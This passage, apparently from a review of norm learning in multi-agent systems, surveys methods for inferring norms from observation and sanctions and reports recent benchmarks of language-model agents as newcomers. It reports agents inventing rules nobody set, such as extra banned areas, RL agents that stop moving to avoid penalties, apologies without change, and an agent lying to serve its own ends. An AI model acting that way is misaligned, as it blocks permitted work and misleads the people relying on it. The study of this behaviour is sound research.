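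Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, remove the need for a fixed list. They write a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of norms by combining conditions, and give each norm a starting probability. Having no norm starts at 50%, and simpler norms start higher than complicated ones. The program then searches as follows:

1. Generate a random norm from the grammar.
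2. Replace a randomly chosen part of it with a new part from the grammar.
3. Compare the new norm with the old one, based on how well each explains the observations and how probable it was at the start.
4. Always move to the new norm if the comparison favours it. Otherwise move to it with a probability that depends on how much worse it is.
5. Repeat from step 2 thousands of times, and see which norms come up most often or have the highest probability.

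Occasionally accepting a worse norm keeps the search from getting stuck on one that no small change would improve.

The main test used a simulated robot arm that moved five blocks between three zones. After putting a red block in zone 1, the arm had to put the next block in zone 2, except that it could put square blocks in zone 3. Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs in which the arm ignored the norm from zero to 55%. When that share was 25% or less, the most probable norm was the true one or an equivalent. At higher shares, having no norm sometimes explained the behaviour better. If the observer adopted the norm that appeared most often in the search, its behaviour had a precision of 77% to 98% and a recall of 88% to 98%.

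They also repeated the earlier 35-place test, which had 1,932 candidate norms. With 1% non-compliance, the search, which doesn't need a list of candidates, had slightly higher precision than the method that checked every candidate (68% against 65%) but lower recall (90% against 96%). With 30% non-compliance, the search did somewhat worse on both measures.

However, repeated searches did not settle on the same distribution of norms. A standard measure of their disagreement should fall towards 1 as the searches get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The search can therefore find a good norm without giving a reliable estimate of how likely that norm is. The observer also knew how often the arm ignored the norm, which a newcomer would have to estimate.

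A grammar can express only the norms its vocabulary allows. If the grammar has no term for people unloading trucks, robot 21 will never generate the true norm. The robot might find a substitute, such as a ban between 9 and 11 in the morning, but that would fail when a truck arrived late.

### When the norm changes during learning

Old evidence can outweigh new evidence for a long time. Suppose robot 21 watches 100 trips without a crossing and becomes almost certain of the ban. The operator then opens the bay, and robots that hear of the change start crossing on 30% of trips. On average, robot 21 needs to watch about 64 more trips before it considers the ban as likely as not. Until then, it keeps taking the longer route.

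One remedy is to cap the odds. If robot 21 never lets them exceed 100 to 1, it needs only about ten trips on average to get back to even odds. But a cap also makes the robot easier to mislead. If the ban is still in force and robot 12 crosses twice in a row, the odds fall from the cap to even, and robot 21 may follow it into the bay. The best cap depends on how often the norms change, how often robots disobey them and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

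The basic version of plan recognition cannot correct its conclusions when norms change. If it records a robot crossing the bay before the operator introduces the ban, it permanently marks the bay as not prohibited. It also cannot identify an obligation that begins after learning has started, because the robots' earlier behaviour has already removed that obligation from the list of candidates.

Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that gradually updating methods can follow a slow drift but tend to lag behind an abrupt change. They add that many similar learners entering a system may hold one another back. If ten newcomers all copy the early behaviour they see, they give one another fresh evidence for the old norm, and each is less likely to discover the new one.

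Version labels help even if robot 21 cannot read the norms. When the version number in other robots' messages changes, robot 21 can reset its odds. It should then give more weight to robots that use the new version, since those with the old one still follow the old rule. This doesn't work for unwritten conventions, which have no version number.

### What watching can never settle

A newcomer could not infer some norms even with unlimited time and computing power. Huang, Ruan and colleagues (2016), in *Normative Multiagent Systems*, study norms whose requirements depend on an internal state that the newcomer cannot see. At a junction where two directions take turns, for example, a robot's right to go depends on which direction went last, and a newcomer can't tell this from the positions of the waiting robots.

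Formally, such a norm set consists of a set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that determines which actions are forbidden in each combination of internal state and visible situation, and a rule for updating the internal state as events occur. An ordinary norm set has only one internal state, so it always forbids the same actions in the same visible situation.

Some objectives need norms with memory, meaning more than one internal state. Suppose two customers keep ordering from a supplier that can serve only one at a time. A norm without memory can forbid serving the first, forbid serving the second, or forbid neither. A customer the supplier is forbidden to serve never gets anything, and if neither is forbidden, the supplier can still ignore one of them forever. A norm with memory can make the supplier take turns, but such norms are harder to design. Deciding whether a suitable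 norm set exists is EXPTIME-complete, which means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst cases. The problem is NP-complete for norm sets with a single internal state.

Huang and colleagues assume that the newcomer has a list of possible norm sets, that one of them is in force, and that it sees only part of what happens. They then ask two questions:

- Must watching succeed? It must if there is some number of steps after which the newcomer's observations always rule out every other norm set, whatever the newcomer does.
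- Can clever action succeed? It can if at least one possible course of events would give the newcomer observations that only the true norm set could produce.

A program can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer is sure to find out by watching which norm set is in force. It runs the true norm set side by side with each of the others and keeps only the pairs of runs that look identical to the newcomer. If such a pair can continue forever, the newcomer may never find out. Because the model has finitely many states, the program only has to look for a loop.

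Deciding whether a newcomer can learn the norms by choosing its actions cleverly is PSPACE-complete. This makes the problem at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and no efficient algorithm for it is known. The program has to track every situation that fits what the newcomer has seen so far, and the number of possible sets of situations grows exponentially with the size of the system. Huang and colleagues therefore suggest first checking whether the newcomer is certain to learn the norms by watching, and tackling the harder problem only if it isn't.

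They illustrate the difference with a supplier that has many customers and serves one at a time. It serves them in a fixed rotation under one norm set and in the order their requests arrived under the other. Every customer wants the same product and orders again as soon as it is served. A newcomer joins and can see which customers are waiting.

The two norm sets then look identical, because a customer that has just been served goes to the back of the queue, which is also its place in the rotation. The newcomer can only place its order and wait, so it will never learn which norm set is in force.

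Now suppose the newcomer may cancel its request and submit it again. In the rotation, it keeps its place directly after the same customer, but in the queue it loses its place, and after it has cancelled and reordered at least twice, other customers come in between. So the newcomer can identify the norm set without breaking any rule, though with some delay. A newcomer that never cancels will remain uncertain, so watching alone still does not guarantee success.

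A designer can also change the norms to make them easier to recognise. Huang and colleagues replace the ordinary rotation with one that skips a customer each time. Its order differs from the queue's, so every newcomer eventually learns whether the rotation or the queue is in force, no matter how the newcomer acts. However, if the number of customers is even, the new rotation keeps serving the same half of them and never serves the rest.

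## Inferring norms from sanctions

When robot 21 watches other robots comply with a norm, it sees them avoid something but has to guess why. A penalty narrows the possible reasons, because it suggests that somebody objected to what an agent had just done or failed to do. After losing 50 steps of service, robot 21 can look for the cause in its own recent actions. It can also learn from watching the operator penalise other robots, without being penalised itself.

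### Tracing a penalty to an act

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, describe how an agent can do this for prohibitions. In their example, agents walk around a park and eat, some of them litter, and a few yell at those who do. A newcomer learns the norm in six steps:

1. Record events. The newcomer logs who did what, up to a fixed history length such as the last 20 events.
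2. Recognise a sanction. It starts with a set of actions that it treats as sanctions, such as yelling or shaking one's head.
3. Take the window before it. For each sanction, it extracts the last few events involving the sanctioned agent and the one that sanctioned it.
4. Mine the windows for patterns. It discards very common events, such as moving, and calculates the support of each remaining pattern, meaning the share of windows that contain it.
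5. Form candidates. Any pattern whose support reaches a chosen threshold becomes a candidate prohibition.
6. Verify them. It asks a nearby agent about each candidate in turn.

In the paper's example, the newcomer has seen ten sanctions and examines the three events before each. Eating, littering, and eating followed directly by littering appear before all ten sanctions, while littering followed directly by eating appears before five. A threshold of 50% keeps all four patterns as candidates, and a threshold of 100% keeps the first three. The newcomer cannot tell from mining whether the offence was eating or littering, because both came before every sanction. It therefore asks whether eating is prohibited and, if the answer is no, asks about littering.

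The program treats littering twice as a separate pattern, since a community might tolerate one piece of litter but not two.

A strict threshold can discard the real norm and keep a false one. In one simulation, four of 100 agents punished littering. One newcomer found seven candidate norms with a threshold of 25%, three with 50%, and only one, eating, with 100%. The strictest threshold excluded littering because it appeared in only half of that agent's windows. Savarimuthu and colleagues do not explain why.

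### When the offence is an omission

If an agent breaks an obligation, the newcomer cannot find the offence in the window, because the offence is something that did not happen. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Obligation Norm Identification in Agent Societies*, deal with this by comparing penalised behaviour with unpenalised behaviour. Their example is a restaurant where waiters yell at customers who don't tip. The method has four steps:

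1. Separate the visits that led to a penalty from those that did not.
2. Find patterns that recur in the penalised visits, such as paying and then leaving.
3. Find the unpenalised visits that contain the same pattern.
4. Look for anything extra in those visits, such as a tip between paying and leaving. If enough of them contain it, it becomes a candidate obligation.

The second and fourth steps each have their own support threshold. An invented log of six diners shows how the settings affect the result.

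| Diner | Events | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Order, eat, pay, leave | Yes |
| C, D and E | Order, eat, pay, tip, leave | No |
| F | Order, eat, pay, leave | No, because the waiter did not notice |

Suppose the newcomer looks only at the last two events before each penalty, paying and leaving, so it cannot see that A and B also ordered and ate. All four unpenalised diners ordered, ate, paid and left, and three of them tipped. Ordering and eating therefore each have 100% support as missing acts, and tipping has 75%. The next table repeats this calculation for other windows. The calculation ignores the order of events, which the real program also uses.

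| Events in window | What A and B did in it | Candidates at a 100% threshold | Candidates at a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave | Order, eat, pay | Order, eat, pay, tip |
| 2 | Pay, leave | Order, eat | Order, eat, tip |
| 3 | Eat, pay, leave | Order | Order, tip |
| 4 | Order, eat, pay, leave | None | Tip |

Only a window of four events with a 75% threshold gives tipping as the sole candidate. At a 100% threshold, the newcomer never finds the norm, because the waiter missed diner F. A longer window helps with obligations because it rules out everything the penalised diners did do. It can make prohibitions harder to identify, because each extra event is another possible offence.

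### Results from the simulated restaurant

Savarimuthu and colleagues tested the method with 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not and four waiters who penalised some of the non-tippers. One agent tried to infer the norm 20 times with each window length.

| Events in window | Tipping was the only candidate | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | About 4 |
| 2 | 30% | More than 2 |
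| 3 | 55% | Fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one event, the agent failed to find tipping at all in 30% of attempts. Extending the window from five events to ten made no difference, because a customer did at most five things before a penalty. With only 20 attempts per setting, these percentages are rough.

The thresholds strongly affected how many candidates the agent had to verify. With both at 100%, it found nine. Lowering either one to 50% raised the number to 35 or 37, and lowering both raised it to 57.

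The agent also needs enough memory. With a history fixed at five steps, it ran the inference program 99 times before finding the norm. When it could lengthen its history after a failed attempt, it needed 28 runs.

To test how agents drop a norm, the researchers stopped the waiters from penalising anyone between steps 300 and 600. Agents rechecked the norm 50 steps after finding it and deleted it if they could no longer infer it. They began to lose the norm at about step 400, and by step 500 none had it. After penalties resumed at step 600, some agents had found the norm again by step 700, and all had by step 850.

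Dropping a norm this way makes sense for a custom that lapses when nobody enforces it, but it would be dangerous for the loading-bay ban. If the bay's camera failed for 300 steps, robots using this method could delete a rule that still protects people.

An agent that moves between communities can avoid some relearning by saving the norms of each community it leaves. In the park simulation, about 80% of agents on average had identified the norm when they kept these records, compared with 50% when they did not. Returning agents could check their saved norms immediately, but the records would help less if the norms had changed while the agents were away.

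### Few penalties in a well-behaved community

When a community complies better with its norms, newcomers see fewer sanctions from which to infer them. The published experiments largely avoid this problem because 46% of the restaurant's customers never tipped and 46 of the park's 100 agents started as litterers.

Suppose robots cross the loading bay on 3% of trips despite the ban. The operator penalises half of these crossings, and robot 21 is close enough to see one penalty in five. It sees a penalty on 0.3% of trips, or about one in 333. Seeing five penalties, enough to look for a pattern, would take nearly 1,700 trips on average. If robots crossed on only 0.3% of trips, it would take nearly 17,000. In the earlier example of learning from compliant behaviour, ten trips without a crossing were enough to make a ban more likely than not.

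Plan recognition works poorly when agents often break the norms, so Cranefield and colleagues combined both kinds of evidence in their Bayesian method.

An agent can also forget a norm it has learned because other agents obey it. Alrawagfeh (2015), in *Using Event Calculus for Normative Reasoning of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that knows it must not run red lights. If it goes long enough without seeing another driver run one, it finds no recent penalties and deletes the ban.

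In Alrawagfeh's alternative, an agent infers permissions as well as bans. It collects actions that others repeatedly perform without a penalty and checks them with other agents. It deletes a ban only when it has identified the banned action as permitted.

In a simulated restaurant, Alrawagfeh compared an agent that used permissions with agents that deleted a ban after 10, 25 or 50 runs of the inference program without new evidence for it. The agent that waited only 10 runs deleted bans that were still in force. Longer waits reduced these mistakes but delayed the detection of real repeals. The agent that used permissions avoided the mistakes and detected repeals after fewer events.

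Permissions do not fully solve the problem, however. In another of Alrawagfeh's tests, an agent that used them discarded two bans after 92 events, one on smoking, which had been repealed, and one on dropping things, which was still in force. It recovered the second ban after 110 events. An unpunished act may be lawful, or the monitor may have missed it, as the waiter missed diner F.

### Penalties that mislead

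When a penalty is delayed, an observing agent can blame the wrong act. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention a speeding fine that arrives a couple of days after the offence. Similarly, robot 12 might cross the loading bay, deliver its load, drive to the charger and plug in before its penalty begins. If robot 21 considers only the last three events before the penalty, it will miss the crossing and might conclude that one of the lawful acts was the offence.

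A longer window would include the crossing but also many more patterns. If a pattern can skip events, a sequence of k events contains up to 2^k − 1 patterns, which is seven for three events, 255 for eight and more than a million for 20. Alrawagfeh stored eight events per agent and assumed that the penalty would arrive while the offence was still among them.

Private penalties give observers no evidence of a norm. If the operator sends a fine only to robot 12, robot 21 sees the crossing but no penalty, which looks like evidence that crossing is allowed. Robot 12 can still learn from its own fine, but it may need several before it sees a pattern.

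Some sanctions are hard to recognise even when they happen in public. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* counts refusing to deal with an offender and lowering its reputation as sanctions. A robot that ignores robot 12's request for help may be punishing robot 12 or may just be busy. Cranefield and colleagues note that the sanction-based method assumes an agent can recognise a signal as negative before it knows the community's norms. Alrawagfeh suggests that a future agent could treat any loss of money, time, resources or reputation as a possible sanction. The agent would then catch more real sanctions, but it might also look for norms behind unrelated losses, such as time lost in a traffic jam.

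Other penalties are mistakes or come from agents that punish at random. Savarimuthu and colleagues expect verification to expose random punishers, because a newcomer can ask why they imposed a penalty, but they did not test this. Personal dislikes are harder to filter out. In one of their simulations, all 100 agents had inferred a ban on eating by about step 225 because some punishers disapproved of it. If nobody else in the park had objected to eating, the method would have turned a few agents' preference into a norm for everyone. In the warehouse, a robot that honks whenever another overtakes it might similarly lead others to infer a ban on overtaking, which it has no authority to impose.

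Cranefield and colleagues allow for such errors with three probabilities: that somebody notices a violation, that a noticed violation leads to a sanction, and that an agent receives a penalty unrelated to any norm. Suppose the monitor notices 60% of forbidden crossings and penalises 80% of those it notices, or 48% overall, and that 1% of all trips end in an unrelated penalty. A crossing then leads to a penalty about 48.5% of the time if there is a ban and 1% of the time if there isn't, so a penalty after a crossing favours a ban by about 48.5 to 1.

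The crossing itself is evidence against a ban, and in the earlier example it divided the odds of a ban by ten. A penalised crossing therefore multiplies the odds by about 4.9, while an unpenalised one divides them by about 19. If robot 21 starts with odds of 1 to 20, one penalised crossing raises the probability of a ban from 5% to 20%, so a single mistaken penalty is not enough to convince it. A second penalised crossing raises the probability to 54%.

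### Verifying candidates in an open system

Mining often leaves several candidates with equal support, so the newcomer has to ask other agents which one is the norm. Savarimuthu and colleagues argue that asking a specific question, such as whether tipping is required after paying, is more efficient than asking for every norm in the restaurant. The newcomer's own evidence also gives it some protection against lies, although another agent can still falsely confirm a candidate. The researchers suggest asking several agents, or leaving without a tip to see what happens.

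In the park, agents identified the norm faster when they could ask any agent that already knew it than when they could ask only the four punishers. However, agents that learned the norm from the same punisher are not independent sources.

*Norms of Behaviour and Their Identification and Verification in Open Multi-Agent Societies* (Alrawagfeh, Brown and Mata-Montero, 2011) adapts verification to agents with different internal designs. Some may have no concept of a norm, and others may have a reason to lie. In the paper's example, an agent called Fan asks another, Thermo, whether opening the window is allowed. Thermo wants the window open, so it says yes even though opening it is prohibited. Fan opens it and receives the penalty.

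In the revised method, Fan asks Thermo to open the window on its behalf. Fan sends this request to several agents using a standard protocol for offering work. It infers that the act is prohibited if most of them refuse, and permitted if most offer to do it. Fan then rejects all the offers, because the request was only meant to test whether the act is allowed.

Alrawagfeh tested this in a simulated restaurant with a newcomer, a supervisor and 20 customers, ten of whom had no concept of a norm. The restaurant prohibited dropping things, smoking and yelling. The newcomer consulted three randomly chosen customers about each candidate norm. Over ten runs, it identified all three bans after an average of 165.5 observed events when it asked about norms, and after 43.4 when it asked customers to perform the acts.

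The setup strongly favoured the second method. All 20 customers could respond to a request, but only ten could answer a question about norms. When the newcomer chose three at random, there was a 50% chance that at least two understood the question, so direct verification could fail half the time even if everyone was honest. The result supports using a question that every agent can understand, but the experiment did not test whether the second method prevents lying.

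It also did not test whether a refusal reliably indicates a prohibition. A robot might refuse to cross the loading bay because its battery is low, and robot 12 might accept because it ignores the ban. If the other robots noticed that robot 21 never accepted an offer, they might stop responding.

The method would be difficult to extend to obligations, which Alrawagfeh's program does not infer. Robot 21 would have to ask another robot to neglect a duty, such as reporting a dropped load. If that robot had not dropped anything, it would have no duty to neglect, and Robot 21 would learn nothing from its answer.

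## What language-model agents learn as newcomers

The inference methods described so far need a programmer to supply something in advance, such as a list of possible norms, a grammar for generating them or a set of signals that count as sanctions. An agent that runs on a language model may need none of these, because it can write down a guess in ordinary language and may recognise a kind of rebuke it has never met. In 2024, Savarimuthu and colleagues proposed agents that would notice when another agent had told them off, reason about what that agent expected, and infer the norm. They would then store the norm in memory, so nobody would have to retrain the model after each discovery.

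Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) built an early version in *Normative Modules*. In their fruit-harvesting game, institutions announce which kinds of harvesting are acceptable, but the group may not obey all of them. One newcomer had a "normative module", a component for inferring from the others' behaviour which institution they obeyed. This newcomer identified the institution faster than one without the module, and was better at ignoring an institution that nobody obeyed. The institutions announced the norms, so the newcomer did not have to discover their content.

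Language models already know many common norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked five models about 30 short stories involving knocking on doors, littering, queueing, punctuality and giving up a seat. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL answered more than 96% of the questions correctly. But these norms appear throughout the models' training text, unlike a rule peculiar to one warehouse. Two studies from autumn 2026 therefore used invented norms, which a newcomer could learn only from the community it joined.

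### An arbitrary rule in a simulated café

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, placed a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, along with other agents that followed a hidden norm. The newcomer had two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The researchers wrote 50 arbitrary norms in four families:

- Access norms limit where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave through the left door.
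- Procedure norms limit how or when they may act, for example by allowing moves only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms set the shape of the queue at the counter, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms divide up shared resources, for example by assigning a door to each shirt colour.

The café enforces these norms without regimentation, so an agent can make a forbidden move, but it then loses 20 points and is marked with a red cross for one step. Each goal is worth 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer may see another agent penalized.

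The newcomer has 200 steps to learn. At each step, it sees a picture of the café and a list of everyone's positions, chooses a move, and writes down its best guess at the norm. The researchers tell it in the prompt that a norm may apply. They then freeze the final guess and give it to the agent in new test episodes, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout, such as a library. In each test, the shortest route breaks the norm, so that an agent can't comply by accident. A test counts as a joint success only if the agent completes both goals without violating the norm.

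| Joint success | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, unfamiliar layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
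| Best human result per norm | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% | 88% |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures came from not knowing the norm, since its success rate more than doubled when the researchers stated the norm in the prompt. The difference was greatest for queues, where success rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. Opus 5 had little trouble with the tasks themselves and completed 95.7% of its goals. Both models' success rates fell only slightly in unfamiliar layouts, so much of what they had learned was not tied to the café's floor plan. The ranking of the models is less certain, because each had only one learning run per norm and a poor final guess counted against it in all six tests.

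The human figure shows that people can learn these norms, but it overstates how well a typical person does because it includes only the best result for each norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, an average of four attempts per norm.

Four smaller open-weight models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café. Their errors also made the rest of the community take longer routes and earn less. Li and colleagues also trained programs by trial and error, with a million steps of practice for each norm. The better of the two network designs reached 12.7%. Without penalties, these programs completed nearly every task in the café but usually broke the norm. With penalties, they spent more than half of their steps waiting, and in about a fifth of the tests they never moved at all, which would have counted as good performance if only violations were measured.

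### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly during the first 50 steps but little after that, although many were still wrong. The agents kept breaking the norms and receiving penalties, so they still had evidence to learn from.

The agents' guesses about the norms improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol decided that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Every violation in this café draws an immediate penalty, so a single unpenalised move of this kind disproves the rule. The agent held its guess from step 40 to step 96, even though it saw other agents make 173 such moves without a penalty, and abandoned it only when it received a penalty itself.

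Human participants, by contrast, mostly said that they had relied on watching others, or on others' experience and their own about equally. This comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models. In the prompts that Li and colleagues publish, the newcomer's memory covers its last ten steps, including whether it received a penalty, and retains up to five earlier penalties. Penalties on other agents appear only as red crosses in the current picture. The newcomer had no record of them at the next step unless it had mentioned them in its written reasoning, which the memory also keeps for ten steps. Testing the models with a memory that logged everyone's penalties would show how much of the difference is due to the models. The memory's limits would not explain the 173 moves, because the counterexamples were in front of the newcomer at every step.

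The final guesses also contained many rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the guessed rules. Of those Opus 5 wrote, 43% were invented and another 29% repeated instructions from the task. For one queueing norm, Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a required exit route and several areas to avoid. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian newcomer also learned many false norms alongside the real ones. Opus 5 still had the highest success rate, probably because an agent can obey an unnecessary ban and reach its goal by a longer route, although such detours would take extra time in a busy warehouse.

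Models appear to learn more from others when the norms concern conversation. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) put six models into simulated group chats whose members followed a hidden norm, such as responding to bad news with dark humour, and reacted when the newcomer broke it. Each model took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to commit fewer breaches after their first if others had demonstrated the norm more often before it. The correlations were modest, at −0.33 and −0.24, and the four open-weight models showed no clear relationship.

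The correlation does not prove that the models learned from the demonstrations, because a model whose usual style happens to suit a norm will first breach it later, and breach it less often after that, whether or not it learns anything. These norms are also easier to learn than NormGym's. Dark humour is a familiar way of speaking, so the model only has to notice that the group is using it, whereas it has to work out a zigzag queue from the positions of the queue's members.

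Habits can also keep agents from following a local norm. The six models complied 99% of the time when the norm called for informal address, but only 64% of the time when it called for formal address. Robot 21 might similarly keep applying a rule that is common in other warehouses.

Jacniacki and Bilski also measured how often a model tried to repair a breach after a sanction. Opus 4.7 did so 84.3% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.7%, and the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1, 57.6%. The models responded more often to direct criticism (80.4%) than to mocking imitation (61.4%), which suggests they sometimes missed the irony. But an apology alone could count as a repair, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* warns that agents may apologise and promise to change without doing so. NormGym avoids this problem by counting only moves and completed goals.

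### Training a model to learn norms

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, so it could not succeed by memorising the training norms. They trained a separate version for each family of norms and compared four training tasks.

| Training task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 0% |
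| Pick the true norm from a list | 17% → 47% | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted and efficient move | 26% → 56% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53% → 80% | 0% |
| Choose moves and judge others' moves | 40% → 70% | 13.7% |

The model improved considerably at every exercise, but little of this improvement carried over to the café. The joint success rate of 13.7% represents seven successes in 51 tests, three for each of 17 norms. Another training run might give a noticeably different figure.

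Even after training, the model's guesses barely changed when it watched other agents. One possible reason is that each exercise gave the model a single moment, the history leading up to it and a specific question, whereas in the café the agent had to keep its own running guess and decide when the evidence was strong enough to change it. The most successful version was not directly trained to do this, because its reward depended on its choice of move or its judgement of another agent's move. The researchers did not fine-tune a larger model, which might benefit more.

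### A debate with a hidden entry rule

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) studied norms about the wording of messages. Two agents running on GPT-5 Nano debated difficult multiple-choice questions and shared their reasoning with a newcomer only if the newcomer's last message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer ran on Gemma-3 4B, a small model that answered more questions correctly when it could read the others' reasoning, so learning the norm would help it.

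The 48 norms included putting a check mark in every message, staying under 30 words, starting with the invented word "gramblix", and replacing every "and" with "drendal". The newcomer went through 50 questions, at first only watching the other two debate and then taking part more and more often.

In the simplest version, the newcomer had a memory of its last ten debates and nothing else. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a Claude Sonnet model, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory is not enough and that a newcomer needs a component dedicated to norms. They tested four such modules, each of which edits the newcomer's message before it goes out:

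1. Direct Edit receives transcripts of the other agents' debates and rewrites the message to match their patterns of communication.
2. Infer + Edit first writes a one- or two-sentence description of the norm and then edits the message to satisfy it.
3. Theory of Mind keeps a record of what the newcomer thinks the norm is and what each other agent appears to think it is. After each debate it combines these into a revised guess.
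4. Contrastive compares messages from agents that know the norm with newcomer messages that met with a refusal, and looks for the difference.

With all four modules, the newcomer followed the norm more often than with the memory-only version, but some of the improvement may come from the wording of the prompts alone. The memory-only prompt includes an instruction to find constructive ways to restart a stalled discussion but no mention of a norm. The modules' prompts include either a statement that there is a hidden rule or, for Direct Edit, an order to match the others.

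In *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) measured how much such a hint can matter. They gave eight models the transcripts of 38 invented group chats, in which the members followed an unstated norm, and asked for the next message. Nobody in the chats sanctioned anyone, so the models could infer the norm only from examples. When the prompt added that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 47.4% to 81.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.8% to 84.2%. GPT-5.5's score hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1's fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the answers and may have favoured its own.

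Adding a one-sentence hint to a prompt is much easier than adding a module, so it makes sense for a builder to try the hint first. It may not be enough, though. All of NormGym's agents received such a hint, and the best of them still failed in almost half of the tests.

### Which modules and norms worked best

Direct Edit was the most reliable module, and newcomers using it followed the norm about 61% of the time. With Infer + Edit, that rate depended heavily on the model and was 63% with Gemma 4 31B, 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If a weaker model writes down the wrong rule, it then applies that rule to every message.

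Adding more layers of reasoning about other minds helped little. In a smaller test with six norms, the Theory of Mind module running on Qwen3 8B followed the norm 20.0% of the time. When it also had to infer what the other agents thought about the newcomer, the rate was 21.1%, and updating the norm took 40% more model calls.

Norms that a module could satisfy with one small addition were the easiest, with an average rate of 61%, compared with 17% for norms requiring an exact count. A module can insert a check mark anywhere, but to use the word "true" exactly twice it has to keep track of the whole message. These rates therefore reflect both how well modules work out a norm and how well they carry it out. NormGym separated the two by testing GPT-5.6 Sol with the norm stated in its prompt, and the debate study would benefit from the same check.

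Some differences in compliance had little to do with the norms themselves. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit started messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 2% of the time when that was the norm. The Contrastive module on the same model included a star symbol 79% of the time when one was required, but never included a required star emoji. The module's editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires an emoji. Before concluding that an agent cannot learn a norm, a builder should check that the agent's other instructions allow it to comply.

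### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues then gave individual community members their own habits. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, while one agent also wrote in lower case and another used many exclamation marks. Neither habit affected whether the others would talk to the newcomer.

The newcomers copied the habits anyway, and combinations of model and module that followed the norm better also copied more habits. Many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji. The Theory of Mind module found this norm, but its written rule also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, the Contrastive module missed the norm and settled on "velmish" instead. The Theory of Mind and Contrastive modules, which focus more on sanctions, reduced the copying somewhat.

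Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary actions over-imitation, and young children do it too. A newcomer that does not know which behaviour matters can safely copy all of it, as long as copying has no downside. Wynn and colleagues cite experiments in which children copied fewer unnecessary actions once those actions had a downside. There is also a simpler reason to expect Direct Edit to copy. It is prompted to match the others' patterns of communication, and the prompt does not distinguish enforced patterns from the rest.

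To test whether the models were copying habits just to be safe, the researchers limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words and told both the newcomer and its module about the limit. They gave the other agents wordy habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet, which would use about half the limit, or writing out at least twelve numbered steps or a historical timeline. A newcomer that weighed the word limit well would have dropped these habits and kept the norm.

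Instead, both norm-following and accuracy fell steeply in nearly every combination. With Gemma 4 31B, the most successful model until then, both fell by more than 50%. The drop was largest in the combinations that had copied most before. This is good evidence that playing safe does not explain all of the copying. But the habits were also longer and more conspicuous than in earlier experiments, so the norm may have been harder to find among them. Repeating the test with the same habits but no word limit would show how much of the drop the limit caused.

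The newcomers often had enough evidence to tell a habit from the norm. If one agent never writes in lower case and the others still share their reasoning with it, lower case cannot be required. Wynn and colleagues suggest building agents that consider whether a response would have been sanctioned if it had lacked a particular behaviour. A simple program could search the transcripts and rule out every feature missing from at least one accepted message, as Oren and Meneguzzi's plan recognition does with possible obligations. This check could not rule out a habit that every member shared.

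### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to resist irrelevant habits

Li and colleagues got a more favourable result from a similar test. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, either leaving through the same door or pausing after every move. The model kept its perfect record on six of the eight, and they report that it never mistook the habit for the norm. Several differences between the studies could explain why the debate agents did worse.

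| | NormGym | Debate study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Mostly smaller models, such as Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B |
| Norms tested | Eight that the model had already mastered | Not limited to mastered norms |
| What the sanction shows | Which move was wrong, immediately | That something in a whole message was wrong |
| Who has the irrelevant habit | Every other agent | Individual agents |
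| What counts as a failure | Breaking the norm or missing a goal | Copying any irrelevant habit |

The choice of norms favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out the norms it found difficult and used eight it had already identified without distractions, for which it probably had strong evidence. Even so, its performance fell on two of the eight, both of which banned a particular door. In one of these, it missed the ban and wrote down a false rule about queueing and giving way, which it had inferred from the other agents' habit of pausing.

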